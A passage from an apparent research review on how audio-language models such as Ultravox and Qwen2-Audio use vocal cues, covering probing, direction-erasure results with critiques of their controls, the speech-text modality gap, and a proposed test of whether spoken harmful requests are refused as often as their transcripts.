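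Two of the three models do worst on emotion, and it appears latest in all three. As with images, a late reading from the logit lens doesn't show that the computation happens late. When Yang and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the audio, accuracy usually dropped sharply. The models take these properties directly from the audio tokens, much as Qwen3-VL does when it names objects from image tokens.

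They also raised DeSTA2's accuracy on animals by about three points from a score near 19%, a relative gain of 16.3%, by adding activations from an earlier layer to a later one. This resembles back-patching and needs no new weights. But the gain is small, and they tried several strengths of this addition and reported the one that scored best on the test recordings.

Sound hardly seems to help models identify emotion in dialogue from the television series *Friends*. Billa's strongest cascade identified the emotion in 51.8% of lines from the transcript alone. Ultravox scored 39.8%, Qwen2-Audio 43.6% and Phi-4-Multimodal 30.2%, although all three had the actors' voices. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored almost the same as the cascade, at 51.9%. On sarcasm, the cascade scored 60.0%, Phi-4 61.0% and Gemini 68.1%, so Gemini may be using information from the voice for that task.

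Linear probes can still recover loudness well from the open models' last layers, and pitch less well. Billa concludes that the models keep this information but largely don't use it. Erasing the directions for pitch and loudness in Ultravox lowered scores by only 3.1 points on emotion and 4.0 on sarcasm, which supports his conclusion.

The controls make the erasure results hard to trust, though. The same erasure lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics by 12.9 points, even though pitch shouldn't matter there. In Qwen2-Audio, it lowered accuracy on emotion by 18.0 points, which Billa takes as a sign that the model partly uses the sound. But removing random directions lowered it by 24.4 points. The random erasure removed 159 directions and the acoustic one only two, so neither comparison is well controlled.

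A simple behavioural test would use one sentence spoken in several tones. The transcript would be identical each time, so any change in the answer would have to come from the voice. Text training gives a model words for anger and sarcasm but no practice at combining a sentence with the speaker's pitch. So if a model passed with its language weights tuned but failed with them frozen, even with a larger connector, the components behind the difference would be good candidates for new circuitry.

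### Spoken and written versions of the same task

Speech models, like VLMs, do worse when a question doesn't arrive as text. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) reports that, on two benchmarks, four speech models scored lower on spoken questions than on the same questions in writing. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) finds that the gap is linearly related to how similar the speech and text representations are, and that improving the alignment of individual tokens can raise accuracy on speech. According to *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), earlier work found that speech and text vectors point in similar directions but differ in length, as image and text tokens do.

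A circuit comparison like Nikankin and colleagues' would test whether a model uses the same components to process speech and text. Work on speech is well behind work on vision. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) describes the extent to which speech and text share mechanisms in these models as unexplored.

Speech would suit such a comparison better than pictures because each spoken word has a written counterpart. Researchers could compare the components that matter for processing the spoken word "Paris" with those that matter for the written one. For a model like Ultravox, they could also run the written version through the original Llama-3.1-8B to check whether that model already had the circuit.

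Refusal would be a good task to add to Billa's six, none of which involves harmful requests. A harmful spoken request is usually harmful because of its words, so a model that works like a cascade should refuse it about as often as its text model refuses the transcript. Billa's matched pairs could test this directly. If Ultravox refused fewer spoken requests than its cascade did, comparing its errors with the transcripts would show whether it had failed to recognize the words or had recognized them and answered anyway.
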